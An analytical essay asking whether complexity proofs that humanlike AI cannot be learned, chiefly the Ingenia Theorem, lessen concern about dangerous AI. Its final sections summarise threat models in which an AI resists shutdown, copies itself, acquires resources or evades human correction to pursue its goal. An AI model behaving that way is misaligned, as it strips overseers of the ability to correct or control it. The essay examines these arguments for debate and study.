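# Do proofs that humanlike AI cannot be learned reduce concern about dangerous AI?

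## What the proof says about learning humanlike behaviour

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system competent at roughly the range of tasks that people handle. Some people use the term for a system that does those tasks as well as a person, by whatever method, and others for one that behaves as a person would. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind pursue AGI through machine learning, in which engineers run a procedure that searches for a program to fit a body of data instead of writing the program by hand. Much of the worry about large-scale harm from AI concerns such systems, so a proof that nobody can build them would seem relevant to that worry.

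Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that no feasible procedure can learn humanlike behaviour from data about human behaviour. They call their main result the Ingenia Theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer who attempts the task. They were concerned with psychology rather than safety, and want cognitive scientists to stop treating AI systems as models of the mind. Other people have since used the theorem in arguments about AGI and AI risk. Whether it supports those arguments depends on exactly what it covers, which takes a little theory of computation to explain.

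### Hard problems and learning from samples

Computer scientists classify a problem by how fast the running time of the best method for solving it grows with the size of the input, n. The problem is tractable if the time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The problem is intractable if the time is superpolynomial, meaning that it outgrows every fixed power of n. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ, a superpolynomial function, is a 31-digit number.

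Many problems have solutions that are easy to check but apparently hard to find. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Anyone can check a proposed setting quickly, but n variables have 2ⁿ possible settings. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a tractable method for solving it would yield one for all of them.

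Nearly all specialists expect that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. This conjecture is called P ≠ NP. A slightly stronger version, that NP is not contained in BPP, also covers methods that make random choices and err with small probability. BPP is the class of problems that such methods can solve in polynomial time. Guerzhoy (2026) calls both conjectures "widely believed but unproven" in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. The Ingenia Theorem depends on both, as NP-hardness results generally do when people read them as proofs of intractability.

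To show that a new problem is hard, theorists use a reduction. They take an old problem known to be hard and show that a fast method for the new one could be used to build a fast method for the old one. So if the old problem has no fast method, neither does the new one.

NP-hardness is a worst-case result. Any fast method fails on some instances of an NP-hard problem, but a particular instance may not be one of them. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) gives the example of 2-SAT, the special case of SAT in which each condition in the formula involves at most two variables. SAT is NP-hard, but 2-SAT can be solved efficiently, so a formula is not necessarily hard just because it is a SAT formula.

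Something similar holds when inputs arrive at random. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma prove in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case* that if SAT is hard in the worst case, then for every fast randomised algorithm there is an easily sampled distribution of formulas on which it often errs. They stress that this distribution may differ from one algorithm to another, so the result does not give a single distribution that defeats all algorithms.

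The proof also needs a definition of learning. In the standard one, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner receives random examples, each pairing an input with the output of an unknown rule. It must produce a hypothesis that agrees with the rule on most further inputs. A class of rules counts as learnable only if a single efficient learner succeeds for every rule in the class and every distribution of inputs. This requirement is demanding, and it matters a great deal for the theorem.

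### The problem called AI-by-Learning

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a humanlike AI by machine learning under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many pairs (s, b) as time permits from a distribution D, where s is a situation and b is a behaviour that a human shows in it. In the formal version, each situation is a string of n bits, so n measures how complex situations can be, and each behaviour comes from a finite set B. For each situation s, a subset B_s of B, whose size is fixed, contains the behaviours that humans may display in s.

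A program, in this setting, takes a situation and returns a behaviour. Dr. Ingenia may use any programming language able to express at least simple neural networks, logical circuits or an equivalent class of machines, but the program may be no longer than K, a limit that stands for available memory. The problem AI-by-Learning is then as follows. Given K and a way of sampling from D, find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A such that, with probability at least δ(n) over the random draw of samples,

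Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where s comes from D. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is chance level, the success rate of someone who picks behaviours blindly. The functions δ(n) and ε(n) can be as small as one likes so long as they are non-negligible, which means that for some constant d they stay at or above 1/n^d once n is large. So 1/n² qualifies, and 2⁻ⁿ does not.

Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, of which humans might show 8 in any given situation. Picking at random would produce one of those 8 about 0.78% of the time. With n = 100 and ε(n) = 1/n², a program has to succeed about 0.79% of the time, 0.01 percentage points more than chance, so it could behave unlike any human in 99% of situations and still pass. With δ(n) = 1/n, Dr. Ingenia's method has to produce a program that passes only once in a hundred attempts.

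On realistic data, a very simple program might clear that bar. Consider programs that return the same behaviour in every situation. Their average score across all 1,024 behaviours is exactly chance. But suppose humans might do one behaviour, such as waiting or keeping quiet, in 0.8% of situations rather than the chance rate of 0.78%. The program that always returns that behaviour would clear the bar, and tallying the samples would help Dr. Ingenia find it. AI-by-Learning is hard because a single method must clear the bar for whatever distribution it receives, including distributions in which all behaviours are equally common and the link between situation and behaviour is thoroughly hidden.

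The formula also measures only likeness to human behaviour. It counts a chess blunder that people commonly make as a hit, and a move stronger than any person would find as a miss, because that move lies outside B_s. Van Rooij and colleagues write throughout of "human-like or -level" AI, as if one condition covered both. Their condition captures humanlike behaviour, including human mistakes, but not human-level performance, which means doing a task as well as people do in whatever way.

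### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is an integer k and a way of sampling pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. It comes with a promise that one of two cases holds. In the "perfect" case, some efficient program of length at most k predicts y from x every time. In the "chance" case, no program of length at most k, however slow, predicts y with probability above 1/2 + 2^(−n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. The excess over one half is negligible: with c = 1/2 and n = 10,000 it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The task is to say which case holds. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that this is "a somewhat unnatural problem" with no special connection to cognition. They need it only as the old, hard problem in the reduction, which runs like this:

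1. Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, as Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved.
2. Suppose, for contradiction, that some learning method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
3. Give M the samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem. The strings x play the part of situations, the two values of y play the part of behaviours, and K is set equal to k. Chance level is now one half.
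4. Run M many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best. If M succeeds only once in a hundred runs, a thousand runs will all fail with probability below 1 in 20,000.
5. If the best program clearly beats one half, answer "perfect"; otherwise answer "chance". In the perfect case a good short program exists, so M must sooner or later deliver one that beats chance. In the chance case no program of the permitted length can.

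All this takes polynomial time, so M would give a tractable method for solving Perfect-vs-Chance. Under the standard assumptions, no such method exists, so M cannot exist.

The contradiction comes entirely from step 1, which uses Hirahara's hard distributions. To construct them, Hirahara starts with a logical formula made of ANDs and ORs, with no negations, and considers the smallest number of variables that must be true to make the formula true. Even approximating this number is NP-hard. He then gives each variable a long random string as a key. To generate an example, he tosses a coin to get the bit y and splits y into shares, one for each variable. The shares belonging to a group of variables reveal y if making those variables true satisfies the formula, and otherwise reveal nothing about it. He encrypts each share with its variable's key, and the encrypted shares together form x.

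A program that contains the keys for a satisfying group can decrypt those shares and compute y without error. The program can be short if a small satisfying group exists. But if every satisfying group is large, a short program cannot hold enough keys, and its predictions are no better than chance. Telling these cases apart would therefore answer the NP-hard question about the formula. The distribution is a cryptographic puzzle built to be hard, and it is very different from anything people do when they talk or play chess.

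The proof depends largely on the length limit. Hirahara points out that a rule consistent with his distribution is easy to find by Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving systems of linear equations, but that it is hard to decide whether a short program could do the same job. A learner allowed a longer program would therefore succeed on these same distributions. Van Rooij and colleagues consider that Dr. Ingenia might buy more memory and so raise K to some larger K′. The theorem still applies, because K′ is too small for other distributions, but it is a theorem about fitting the data within a given length limit.

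Theorists call learning "improper" when the hypothesis may be any program that runs in polynomial time. Valiant noted in 1984 that improper learning is also hard under certain cryptographic assumptions, which are stronger than P ≠ NP. Proving that it is NP-hard has been much more difficult. In 2008 Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed that a common style of reduction cannot prove this unless another widely held conjecture about complexity is false. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) avoids that limitation and gives the first NP-hardness results for improperly learning a subclass of polynomial-size circuits. A version of the Ingenia Theorem with a looser length limit therefore seems plausible, but it would have to rest on results other than the one van Rooij and colleagues use.

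### What the authors conclude

Van Rooij and colleagues stress how much they grant Dr. Ingenia. Dr. Ingenia can draw random, unbiased samples at will, and the data contain no noise or error. Any learning method is allowed, including those nobody has invented yet. Success means beating chance by a very small margin, with a probability that is itself small. A program that meets this bar certainly exists, because van Rooij and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that human cognition is a form of computation. The theorem holds even if every candidate program runs fast, so the difficulty it describes is in finding the program, not running it.

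Real engineers have none of these advantages. They train on text and images scraped from the internet, with no reliable record of who did what in which situation. The result is therefore presented as a lower bound on the difficulty, because if the idealised problem is intractable, the real one must be at least as hard.

They first conclude from this that AGI is not inevitable in practice. Anyone who claims it is, they argue, is claiming to have a tractable procedure guaranteed to find it, and the theorem rules out any such procedure. Even if the theorem applies to the human case, this is a modest result, because a search with no guarantee of success may still succeed, and many people who expect AGI soon would not say it is inevitable.

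Their second conclusion is much stronger. They write that any system built in the next few decades is so "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind that it is at best a decoy, their word for a system that seems humanlike in casual use but is not. They hold that existing systems fail even the low standard in the theorem and that better ones will still be wrong in exponentially many situations. The arithmetic above is evidence against the claim about existing systems. If one human behaviour is a little more common than the others, a program that always gives the same answer can meet the standard in the worked example, so it would be strange if a modern language model could not.

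The paper anticipates that readers will find its conclusion hard to square with experience. It explains this by a recurring cycle in which people test an AI system loosely and are impressed, more rigorous tests expose behaviour unlike that of humans, and then a new system appears. It cites studies of speech recognition and of rarer features of language in which this happened. The explanation is coherent and may be correct for many particular systems. But imperfect systems that are steadily improving would be expected to fail in the same way, so these failures do little to show that intractability is the cause.

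The paper also extends the claim from whole minds to large parts of them, such as language, reasoning, problem-solving and perception. It treats these abilities as already general because each operates on an unbounded range of situations. Building the mind in pieces does not avoid the theorem either. If learning every piece and assembling the pieces were both tractable, learning the whole would be tractable too, which contradicts the theorem. However, this argument rules out only the combination, so every piece could still be learnable and the assembly could be the hard part.

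### From the theorem to reassurance about danger

Someone who takes comfort from all this about dangerous AI is relying on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Humanlike cognition cannot feasibly be learned.
2. An AI must be humanlike to be dangerous.
3. So a dangerous AI cannot feasibly be learned.

If (1) and (2) are true, (3) follows. (2) is the bridging premise, and people who are reassured by the theorem alone leave it unstated. Van Rooij and colleagues do not defend it and had no reason to, because their subject was cognitive science. AI-by-Learning does not measure harm or the ability to cause it, so support for (2) has to come from an account of what makes an AI system dangerous.

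The proof addresses only (1), and only for the case where Dr. Ingenia learns solely from samples of human behaviour. Even this narrow result is disputed. In a 2026 critique in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original theorem, Guerzhoy objects that the proof needs D to be an arbitrary distribution and never shows that the human distribution is one of those that are hard to learn.

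## How the proofs are used against AGI claims and against AI risk

People draw three different conclusions from results like the Ingenia Theorem: that AGI is not inevitable, that present AI systems are not minds, and that AI will not cause a catastrophe. Only the third concerns danger, and it does not follow from the other two. Someone can think that AGI is centuries away and that chatbots understand nothing, and still think that AI could do enormous harm.

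### What van Rooij and colleagues say about harm

Van Rooij and colleagues argue only that AGI is not inevitable and that current AI systems are not minds. They accept that a humanlike computer is possible in principle, but quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

Radboud University, where van Rooij and Guest work, put it more strongly in a press release, calling AGI "impossible" and the pursuit of it "a fool's errand". The theorem covers only learning from samples of human behaviour, but someone who read only the press release would probably think it proves that no machine can ever have general intelligence.

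In the main text of the paper, van Rooij and colleagues do not argue that AI is harmless, nor do they discuss extinction or AI escaping human control. They do mention other harms, writing that companies can replace workers with AI only by relying on growing numbers of hidden workers who are badly paid and badly treated. They also cite work that connects AI with authoritarian and white supremacist goals, and leave fuller discussion of such problems to others.

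Van Rooij and Guest are blunter in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short article for psychologists. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning, and that the attempt will meanwhile pollute the planet and exploit underpaid labour. They add that automating science leads to deskilling, in which researchers lose the ability to build theories themselves. The remark about the sun is rhetoric, since the theorem describes how difficulty grows with n and doesn't give a time in years for any particular n. The harms they list are real possibilities even if every attempt at AGI fails. This article's main text does not mention extinction either.

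Several of the same researchers contributed to a position paper by Guest, Suarez and colleagues, *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (2025), which compares AI companies' influence on academia with that of the tobacco and petroleum industries. In Radboud University's account of the paper, a researcher objects to the message that AI is inevitable and that universities must adapt or fall behind. The group mainly worries about what people do with systems that do not work as advertised. Someone with that worry could also think an AI takeover is a fantasy, but van Rooij and colleagues do not offer the theorem as a reason to think so.

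### Landgrebe and Smith on systems that nobody can model

Some writers argue that we should worry less about AI because AGI is impossible, but the best-developed of these arguments do not rely on the hardness of learning. The most detailed is in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear* (2022), by Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. The expanded second edition (2025) keeps the same core argument.

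They address people who fear what the businessman Elon Musk called "an immortal dictator", and their advice is: "Relax. Machines will not rule the world." In a statement for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2022), published by the American Philosophical Association, they direct the same advice at Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence. Their argument, slightly condensed, is:

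1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible.
6. A "Singularity", after which AI development becomes irreversible and uncontrollable, would require an AI that can engineer a machine more intelligent than itself. At first this AI would need help from people, so it would have to communicate persuasively with them.
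7. Only an AGI could do this, so the Singularity is impossible.

Their argument depends largely on what they mean by a complex system. Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the book, lists seven features. The parts and boundaries of such a system change over time. Different kinds of parts interact in different ways, and all four basic physical forces act together. A steady supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium, and its behaviour depends on its surroundings. Averages over its possible states do not predict its path, and small initial differences can grow large. The weather and the stock market are standard examples.

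Landgrebe and Smith claim a much stronger kind of impossibility than intractability. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a suitable program exists but say that nobody can feasibly find it. Landgrebe and Smith think no such program exists, so more time or faster computers would not help. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus.

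The two arguments also start from conflicting views of the mind. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that cognition is a form of computation, while Landgrebe and Smith deny that the brain works like a machine. A sceptic could combine them to argue that if cognition is computation, machine learning cannot feasibly reproduce it, and if it is not, no program can have it. But both arguments would have to succeed, and the sceptic would still need to show that dangerous AI requires humanlike cognition.

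Landgrebe and Smith do try to connect the limits on humanlike AI to AI risk. They define AGI partly as the ability to cope with problems about as well as people do. They then argue that only emulating humans could meet this standard, and that only an AI that met it could bring about the Singularity. Separately, they argue that machines cannot have a will, because every AI application rests on human intentions.

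The claim that emulation is the only route to AGI is doubtful.

 

Landgrebe and Smith call DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go a stunning achievement, and they accept that such programs can outperform people in settings with fixed rules. Nobody emulated a human brain to build these programs. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the method applies only to a narrow set of problems. That may have been true of Go programs, but it does not show that emulation is the only way to handle a wide range of problems.

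Simon also questions whether complex systems resist useful modelling. Exact solutions are out of reach even for three bodies attracting one another by gravity, yet NASA has used approximations to fly very precise missions to asteroids. He also questions what emulation has to achieve. Nobody can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but scientists can build simulated hurricanes that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, engineers might be unable to copy any particular person's brain but still able to build something with human-level intelligence. Simon grants that nobody has shown this to be possible.

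Landgrebe and Smith have also argued that an AGI would need near-perfect models of the complex systems around it to cope with them. Simon points out that people do not have such models either. The best tools anyone has for coping with hurricanes, for example, are flawed computer models. If those are good enough for people to cope, a machine can cope with flawed models too, and if they are not, a machine can match people without coping. Simon writes at the end of his review that he is "still afraid."

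It is now hard to maintain the premise that only an AGI could talk people into helping it. In 2022 Smith dismissed the convincing outputs of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as "clever parlor tricks" because they came mixed with embarrassing errors, but people now hold long conversations with much better models. Landgrebe and Smith argue in the second edition that the limits they claim for AI also apply to large language models, and that such systems are pieces of mathematics that cannot think, feel or will. Even if that is true, a system might persuade people without thinking, feeling or willing.

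### Keller on the blind spots of learning algorithms

Keller's *Artificial, But Not Intelligent* (2023), an essay on the website Against Professional Philosophy, uses computability theory, the study of what algorithms can do when they have unlimited time. The argument runs as follows:

1. One can code any digital data as a whole number, and so treat any program that always halts as a function from numbers to numbers.
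2. Suppose that a master program lists such functions: P_0, P_1, P_2 and so on. Define a new function f(n) = P_n(n) + 1. If P_0(0) = 5 and P_1(1) = 2, then f(0) = 6 and f(1) = 3. A computer can calculate f, but f differs from every P_n at the input n, so it is missing from the list.
3. A learning algorithm is a master program of this kind. It takes training data, which one can code as a number, and returns a program.
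4. So every learning algorithm has blind spots, meaning regularities that it cannot learn. Adding f to the list gives a longer list with a missing function of its own.
5. General intelligence includes the ability to discover any computable regularity in any data, so no learning algorithm has it.
6. Engineers might build an AGI by other means, but it would be slow and prone to error.
7. So superintelligence is "in all probability impossible", and current AI research will not lead to an AGI takeover.

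The "other means" would be a program that some outside physical process keeps changing, much as mutations change organisms. Keller thinks this might even be simple. But such a system could not prove in advance that its changes were correct, so it would make mistakes. It would also be slow, because computers are fast when they exploit known patterns, and a system looking for entirely new patterns has none to exploit. Keller concludes there is no reason to expect an AGI to outperform a team of human programmers with the same computing power.

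The proof in step 2 is standard and correct. It concerns learning, but not the hardness of learning in van Rooij and colleagues' sense, since it would hold even if every computation were instantaneous. The definition in step 5 is a problem because nobody has shown that people can discover every computable regularity. Keller's evidence that people go beyond algorithms is that they do mathematics and write programs, tasks for which no general algorithm exists. But a general algorithm would have to succeed in every case, while people, like computers, succeed only in some. Humans may not meet the step 5 definition of general intelligence, and a machine could match them without meeting it.

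The steps about speed are informal. Keller gives no estimate of how slow an AGI would be, and a system no better than a team of expert programmers could still do a lot of damage. Keller also thinks an AGI could not lock in bad values forever, because nobody, including the AGI itself, could control it. It may be true that bad values would not be locked in forever, but a system whose values nobody can predict or control is close to what people concerned about AI risk fear.

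### Mueller on the idea of AGI

Mueller (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, describes AGI in the subtitle as "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". Milton Mueller directs the Internet Governance Project, which summarised an earlier version of the argument. In steps, it is roughly this:

1. The idea of a machine with general intelligence like that of humans is fundamentally flawed.
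2. People who expect machines to have goals, desires or a motive to preserve themselves are projecting human traits onto them.
3. Even a machine with superior powers of calculation would not gain unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions.
4. So predictions that AGI will wipe out humanity rest on fallacies, and policymakers should deal with the immediate risks of specific applications.

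These objections are to a concept, a habit of thought, and a view of how power works, and they don't rely on learning hardness or any mathematical theorem. The points about motives and power would still matter if somebody built an AGI tomorrow, but their weakness is that they are matters of degree. A machine could cause a catastrophe with far less than unlimited control, so showing that unlimited control is unrealistic leaves most of the question open.

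### Scepticism without an impossibility claim

Many sceptics about AI risk, including several quoted by Landgrebe and Smith, do not claim that AGI is impossible. In 2017, the computer scientist Toby Walsh expected human-level AI within 30 to 40 years but doubted that it would lead to a runaway increase in intelligence. His reasons include diminishing returns, physical limits, and the possibility that going beyond human level would take more computation than is physically possible. The last of these is the closest to an argument from computational complexity. The psychologist Steven Pinker points out that no law makes intelligent agents turn into "ruthless megalomaniacs".

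Landgrebe and Smith complain that such arguments show only that the Singularity might not happen. That is true, but this limited conclusion also makes the arguments easier to believe. People who accept all of them could still disagree about whether the probability of the Singularity is one in ten or one in a million.

Other critics criticize the arguments for worrying about AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). They found a fragmented literature with many bold and often unsubstantiated claims, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the existential-risk thesis as a speculative hypothesis amplified by a financial bubble. Such criticism is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, but it is much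 weaker evidence that AI is safe, because people can argue badly for something true. An impossibility proof would settle more, which probably explains part of its appeal.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think discussing extinction is harmful because it draws attention away from what AI is already doing. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) helps explain why. If superintelligent AI might wipe out or subjugate humanity, that possibility dwarfs every other problem. If superintelligence goes well, some people expect it to solve the other problems, for instance by developing fusion power. Either way, present problems can seem less urgent than they are.

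Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie worry in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, researchers and the public from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. They were responding to a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research group, that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom Landgrebe and Smith quote, wrote in 2016 that the more plausible dangers come from software that is not smart enough to avoid damaging human institutions.

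Such arguments have also moved from popular media into academic philosophy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, name the computer scientist Timnit Gebru among the critics whose objections they examine. The critics want different things. Richards and colleagues want more work on surveillance and manipulation, while the Internet Governance Project warns that fear of AGI can lead to overregulation and centralised control of the digital economy.

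The usual reply is that governments and researchers can work on both kinds of problem. Richards and colleagues partly agree, since they think work on present concerns can also help against existential risks in the longer term. For example, a rule requiring companies to test their systems before release could catch both discriminatory and dangerous behaviour. But better pay for data workers would do nothing to prevent an AI takeover, and legislators have limited time. How much one concern crowds out the other is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a parliament, a newspaper and a research funder.

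The distraction argument also cannot show that the risk of extinction is small. If the danger is real, attention to it is not a distraction, however serious other problems are. The argument therefore needs an independent reason to think the danger is negligible, and the Ingenia Theorem provides one only when combined with the bridging premise.

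## Whether a dangerous system must think or act like a human

The argument works only if "humanlike" means the same thing in the Ingenia Theorem as in the bridging premise, that an AI must be humanlike to be dangerous. The premise sounds most plausible when the word is vague. If "humanlike" means "about as capable as a person", many people who worry about AI would accept something close to the premise, because they expect the worst dangers to come from systems at least that capable. The theorem defines the word much more narrowly, by how often a program's behaviour falls among the behaviours that people show.

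### Humanlike, human-level and dangerous

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), a paper on how to define AGI, distinguishes thinking the way humans do from thinking as well as they do. A system may reach human-level performance by means unlike ours, or be organised in a humanlike way and still perform well below that level. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) gives the example of a program that solves mathematical problems correctly by methods entirely unlike human cognition. Such a program is human-level at those problems but not necessarily humanlike.

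Both papers are largely about how a system thinks, but the condition that van Rooij and colleagues set in AI-by-Learning concerns only a program's behavior. A program could meet it even if its internal workings were nothing like a brain's.

Definitions of AGI differ on whether a system must be humanlike. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects many of them. According to one, what matters is that such systems can replace human brains in tasks ranging from running a mine or a factory to "planning a battle". Another says that human-level AI would make it possible to automate most of the tasks people do for pay. Neither requires the system to do these things as a person would, but the collection also includes a proposal for "human-like general intelligence". The theorem is about whether a machine could plan a battle the way human generals do, including making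 the mistakes they make. Because definitions vary, someone who hears that AGI is unlearnable may conclude instead that no machine will ever plan a battle.

A system can be dangerous without thinking or acting like a human. A program that finds security flaws in hospital software is equally dangerous whether it reads the code as an expert would or tries millions of odd inputs that no expert would bother with. It also doesn't have to be good at anything else. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about usefulness, arguing that AI need not be general to be "groundbreaking and powerful".

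AI companies' safety policies also define danger by capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "high" level in biology and chemistry if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. In cybersecurity, one way to reach that level is to be able to automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have also tied safeguards to capability thresholds. Some thresholds compare models with people. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, has been whether a model could do the work of a junior researcher. The comparison is about how capable the model is, so a model that did the work by bizarre methods would still cross the threshold.

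The companies could be wrong about which abilities are dangerous, and they have commercial reasons to make their products sound powerful. But these are the abilities people are worried about, so an argument meant to reassure them has to show that AI systems will lack those abilities.

### A chess engine that fails the theorem's test

Guerzhoy gives human chess moves as an example of highly structured behaviour, since any model of them has to account for the rules of the game. Chess also shows how much playing well can differ from playing like a human.

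Suppose, for simplicity, that every position has 30 legal moves and that people would only play 3 of them. The situation s is the position, and B_s contains the 3 human moves. Picking a legal move at random gives a human move 10% of the time, which is chance level. To pass the test in AI-by-Learning, a program has to beat chance by some small margin ε.

An engine could beat every human player in the world and still fail the test. Suppose it strongly favors strong moves that no person would consider, and chooses a human move in only 5% of positions. Over 1,000 positions it would match people about 50 times, while blind choice would match them about 100 times, so it would fail however small the required margin over blind choice is.

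A second program runs the same engine, throws away the move it recommends, and plays one of the other 29 at random. In 95% of positions the discarded move was not a human one, so all 3 human moves are still among the 29. In the other 5%, only 2 are left. The program's rate of matching human moves is therefore

0.95 × 3/29 + 0.05 × 2/29 ≈ 10.17%.

This is slightly above chance, so the program passes the theorem's test for any margin below 0.17 percentage points. It never plays the best move it finds, so its chess is very bad. The engine that would beat the world champion fails the same test.

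Real engines choose the same move as strong players much more often than 5% of the time. Many positions have one obviously good move, such as taking back a queen, and both people and engines find it. The example is hypothetical, but it still shows that a system can score high on ability and low on likeness, so the test does not measure ability.

Some AI systems have become very strong without copying people. *The Problem*, an essay on the risks of advanced AI, describes how DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero started with no human games or strategy to learn from and became far better than any human player in three days. But it had the exact rules and a reliable way to tell who had won. Most things people do have neither, so AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence about abilities outside games.

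A system can also be humanlike without being dangerous. A program that reproduced beginners' chess moves, including the ones that lose a queen, would easily pass the chess test and be harmless. Another program might converse just like a considerate, slightly forgetful person with no special training. If it ran on a computer with no internet connection, it would be about as able to crash a power grid as that person is. Some researchers want systems of this kind, and *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* lists better simulations of people among the reasons for building them.

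Some humanlike systems would be dangerous. A faithful imitation of an expert in biological weapons would be dangerous for the same reason the expert is, and a million fast copies of even an ordinary person might be dangerous because of their number. In both cases the danger comes from what the system can do, and its likeness to a human matters only because it gives the system human abilities.

### Arguments that a dangerous AI could be very unlike a human

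Guerzhoy's reply to van Rooij and colleagues disputes their proof but does not address the premise that a dangerous system must think or act like a human. The case against that premise has to come from general arguments about AI risk, many of which predate the theorem and were written in response to other sceptics.

The best-known argument that a dangerous system need not be humanlike is Bostrom's. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he describes a space of all possible minds, in which human minds occupy a tiny corner. Despite their apparent differences, the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains compared with what else is possible. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. *Uncontrollable AI as an Existential Risk*, an introduction to the subject posted on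 the Effective Altruism Forum, retells his standard illustration. A superintelligent system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible keeps building factories until it has used up all the matter it can reach. Its goal doesn't include people's needs, so it does this without hating them.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that very different goals lead to similar intermediate steps. He wrote that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Being switched off would stop it from winning games, and more computing power would help it win more of them. The argument derives these steps from the robot's goal and doesn't assume a humanlike instinct for survival, so people who call such scenarios a projection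 of human drives onto machines miss part of it.

These arguments are good evidence that a dangerous mind could be nothing like a human one, but much weaker evidence that anybody will build such a mind. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that conclusions like Omohundro's apply to a system that consistently maximises some quantity, and that a system can be useful without doing that. For example, a system made of a huge number of reflexes of the form "if X, then do Y" might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to make it tidier. She also notes that trying to take over the universe would take an absurd amount of effort for most goals. Perhaps it would be easier for an AI than for a person, but somebody has to show that it would be easy enough to be worth trying.

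*Uncontrollable AI as an Existential Risk* describes as "anthropomorphic" the common assumption that danger begins when AI is at least as capable as people in most domains. It instead defines an AI as uncontrollable if it can get around nearly all human attempts to correct its decisions or limit its influence. It treats such a conflict as a "game of dominance", in which the AI moves toward the state of the world specified by its goal and people try to stop it. To win, the AI has to make a plan, carry it out by controlling machines or influencing people, measure the results and adjust. It also needs what the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, which here means taking into account that it is part of the plan and that people may interfere with it. An AI can meet this definition without being conscious, and abilities such as moving in three dimensions or using tools may matter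 little.

That seems right, but the essay says only that the AI needs enough skill to beat its human opponents in the given situation, which is nearly true by definition. The disagreement is about how wide a range of skills that would require. If it requires nearly everything people can do, the difference between an uncontrollable AI and a human-level one has little practical importance.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog essay replying to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, comes closest to answering the theorem. Kelly had suggested that only a biological brain could do human-style thinking efficiently, meaning with resources that grow polynomially. His claim is about running a humanlike program, while van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is about finding one, but both lead to the conclusion that humanlike AI is out of reach in practice. The essay doubts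 Kelly's claim and argues that it would matter little even if true, because a superintelligence "doesn't need to do human-style thinking to be dangerous". According to the essay, it needs to be able to predict and influence the physical world.

The essay adds that human thinking is probably not the best method for that job. Evolution shaped brains under constraints unrelated to reasoning, such as energy use and the width of the birth canal, and much of human intelligence is for getting along in a group. Engineers building a problem-solver could leave out a lot of that. This is a good reason to think that human likeness is unnecessary. But the essay also asserts that there is no theoretical or practical reason why a machine couldn't do the relevant computations, and someone impressed by hardness results would want an argument for that.

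Someone can be very sceptical about AGI and still reject the bridging premise. In a discussion under the EA Forum post *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, its author says that current AI cannot carry out the full range of human cognition needed for planning and creativity. The author calls this question "to a large extent orthogonal" to when AI systems will be able to destroy us, and adds that they already can.

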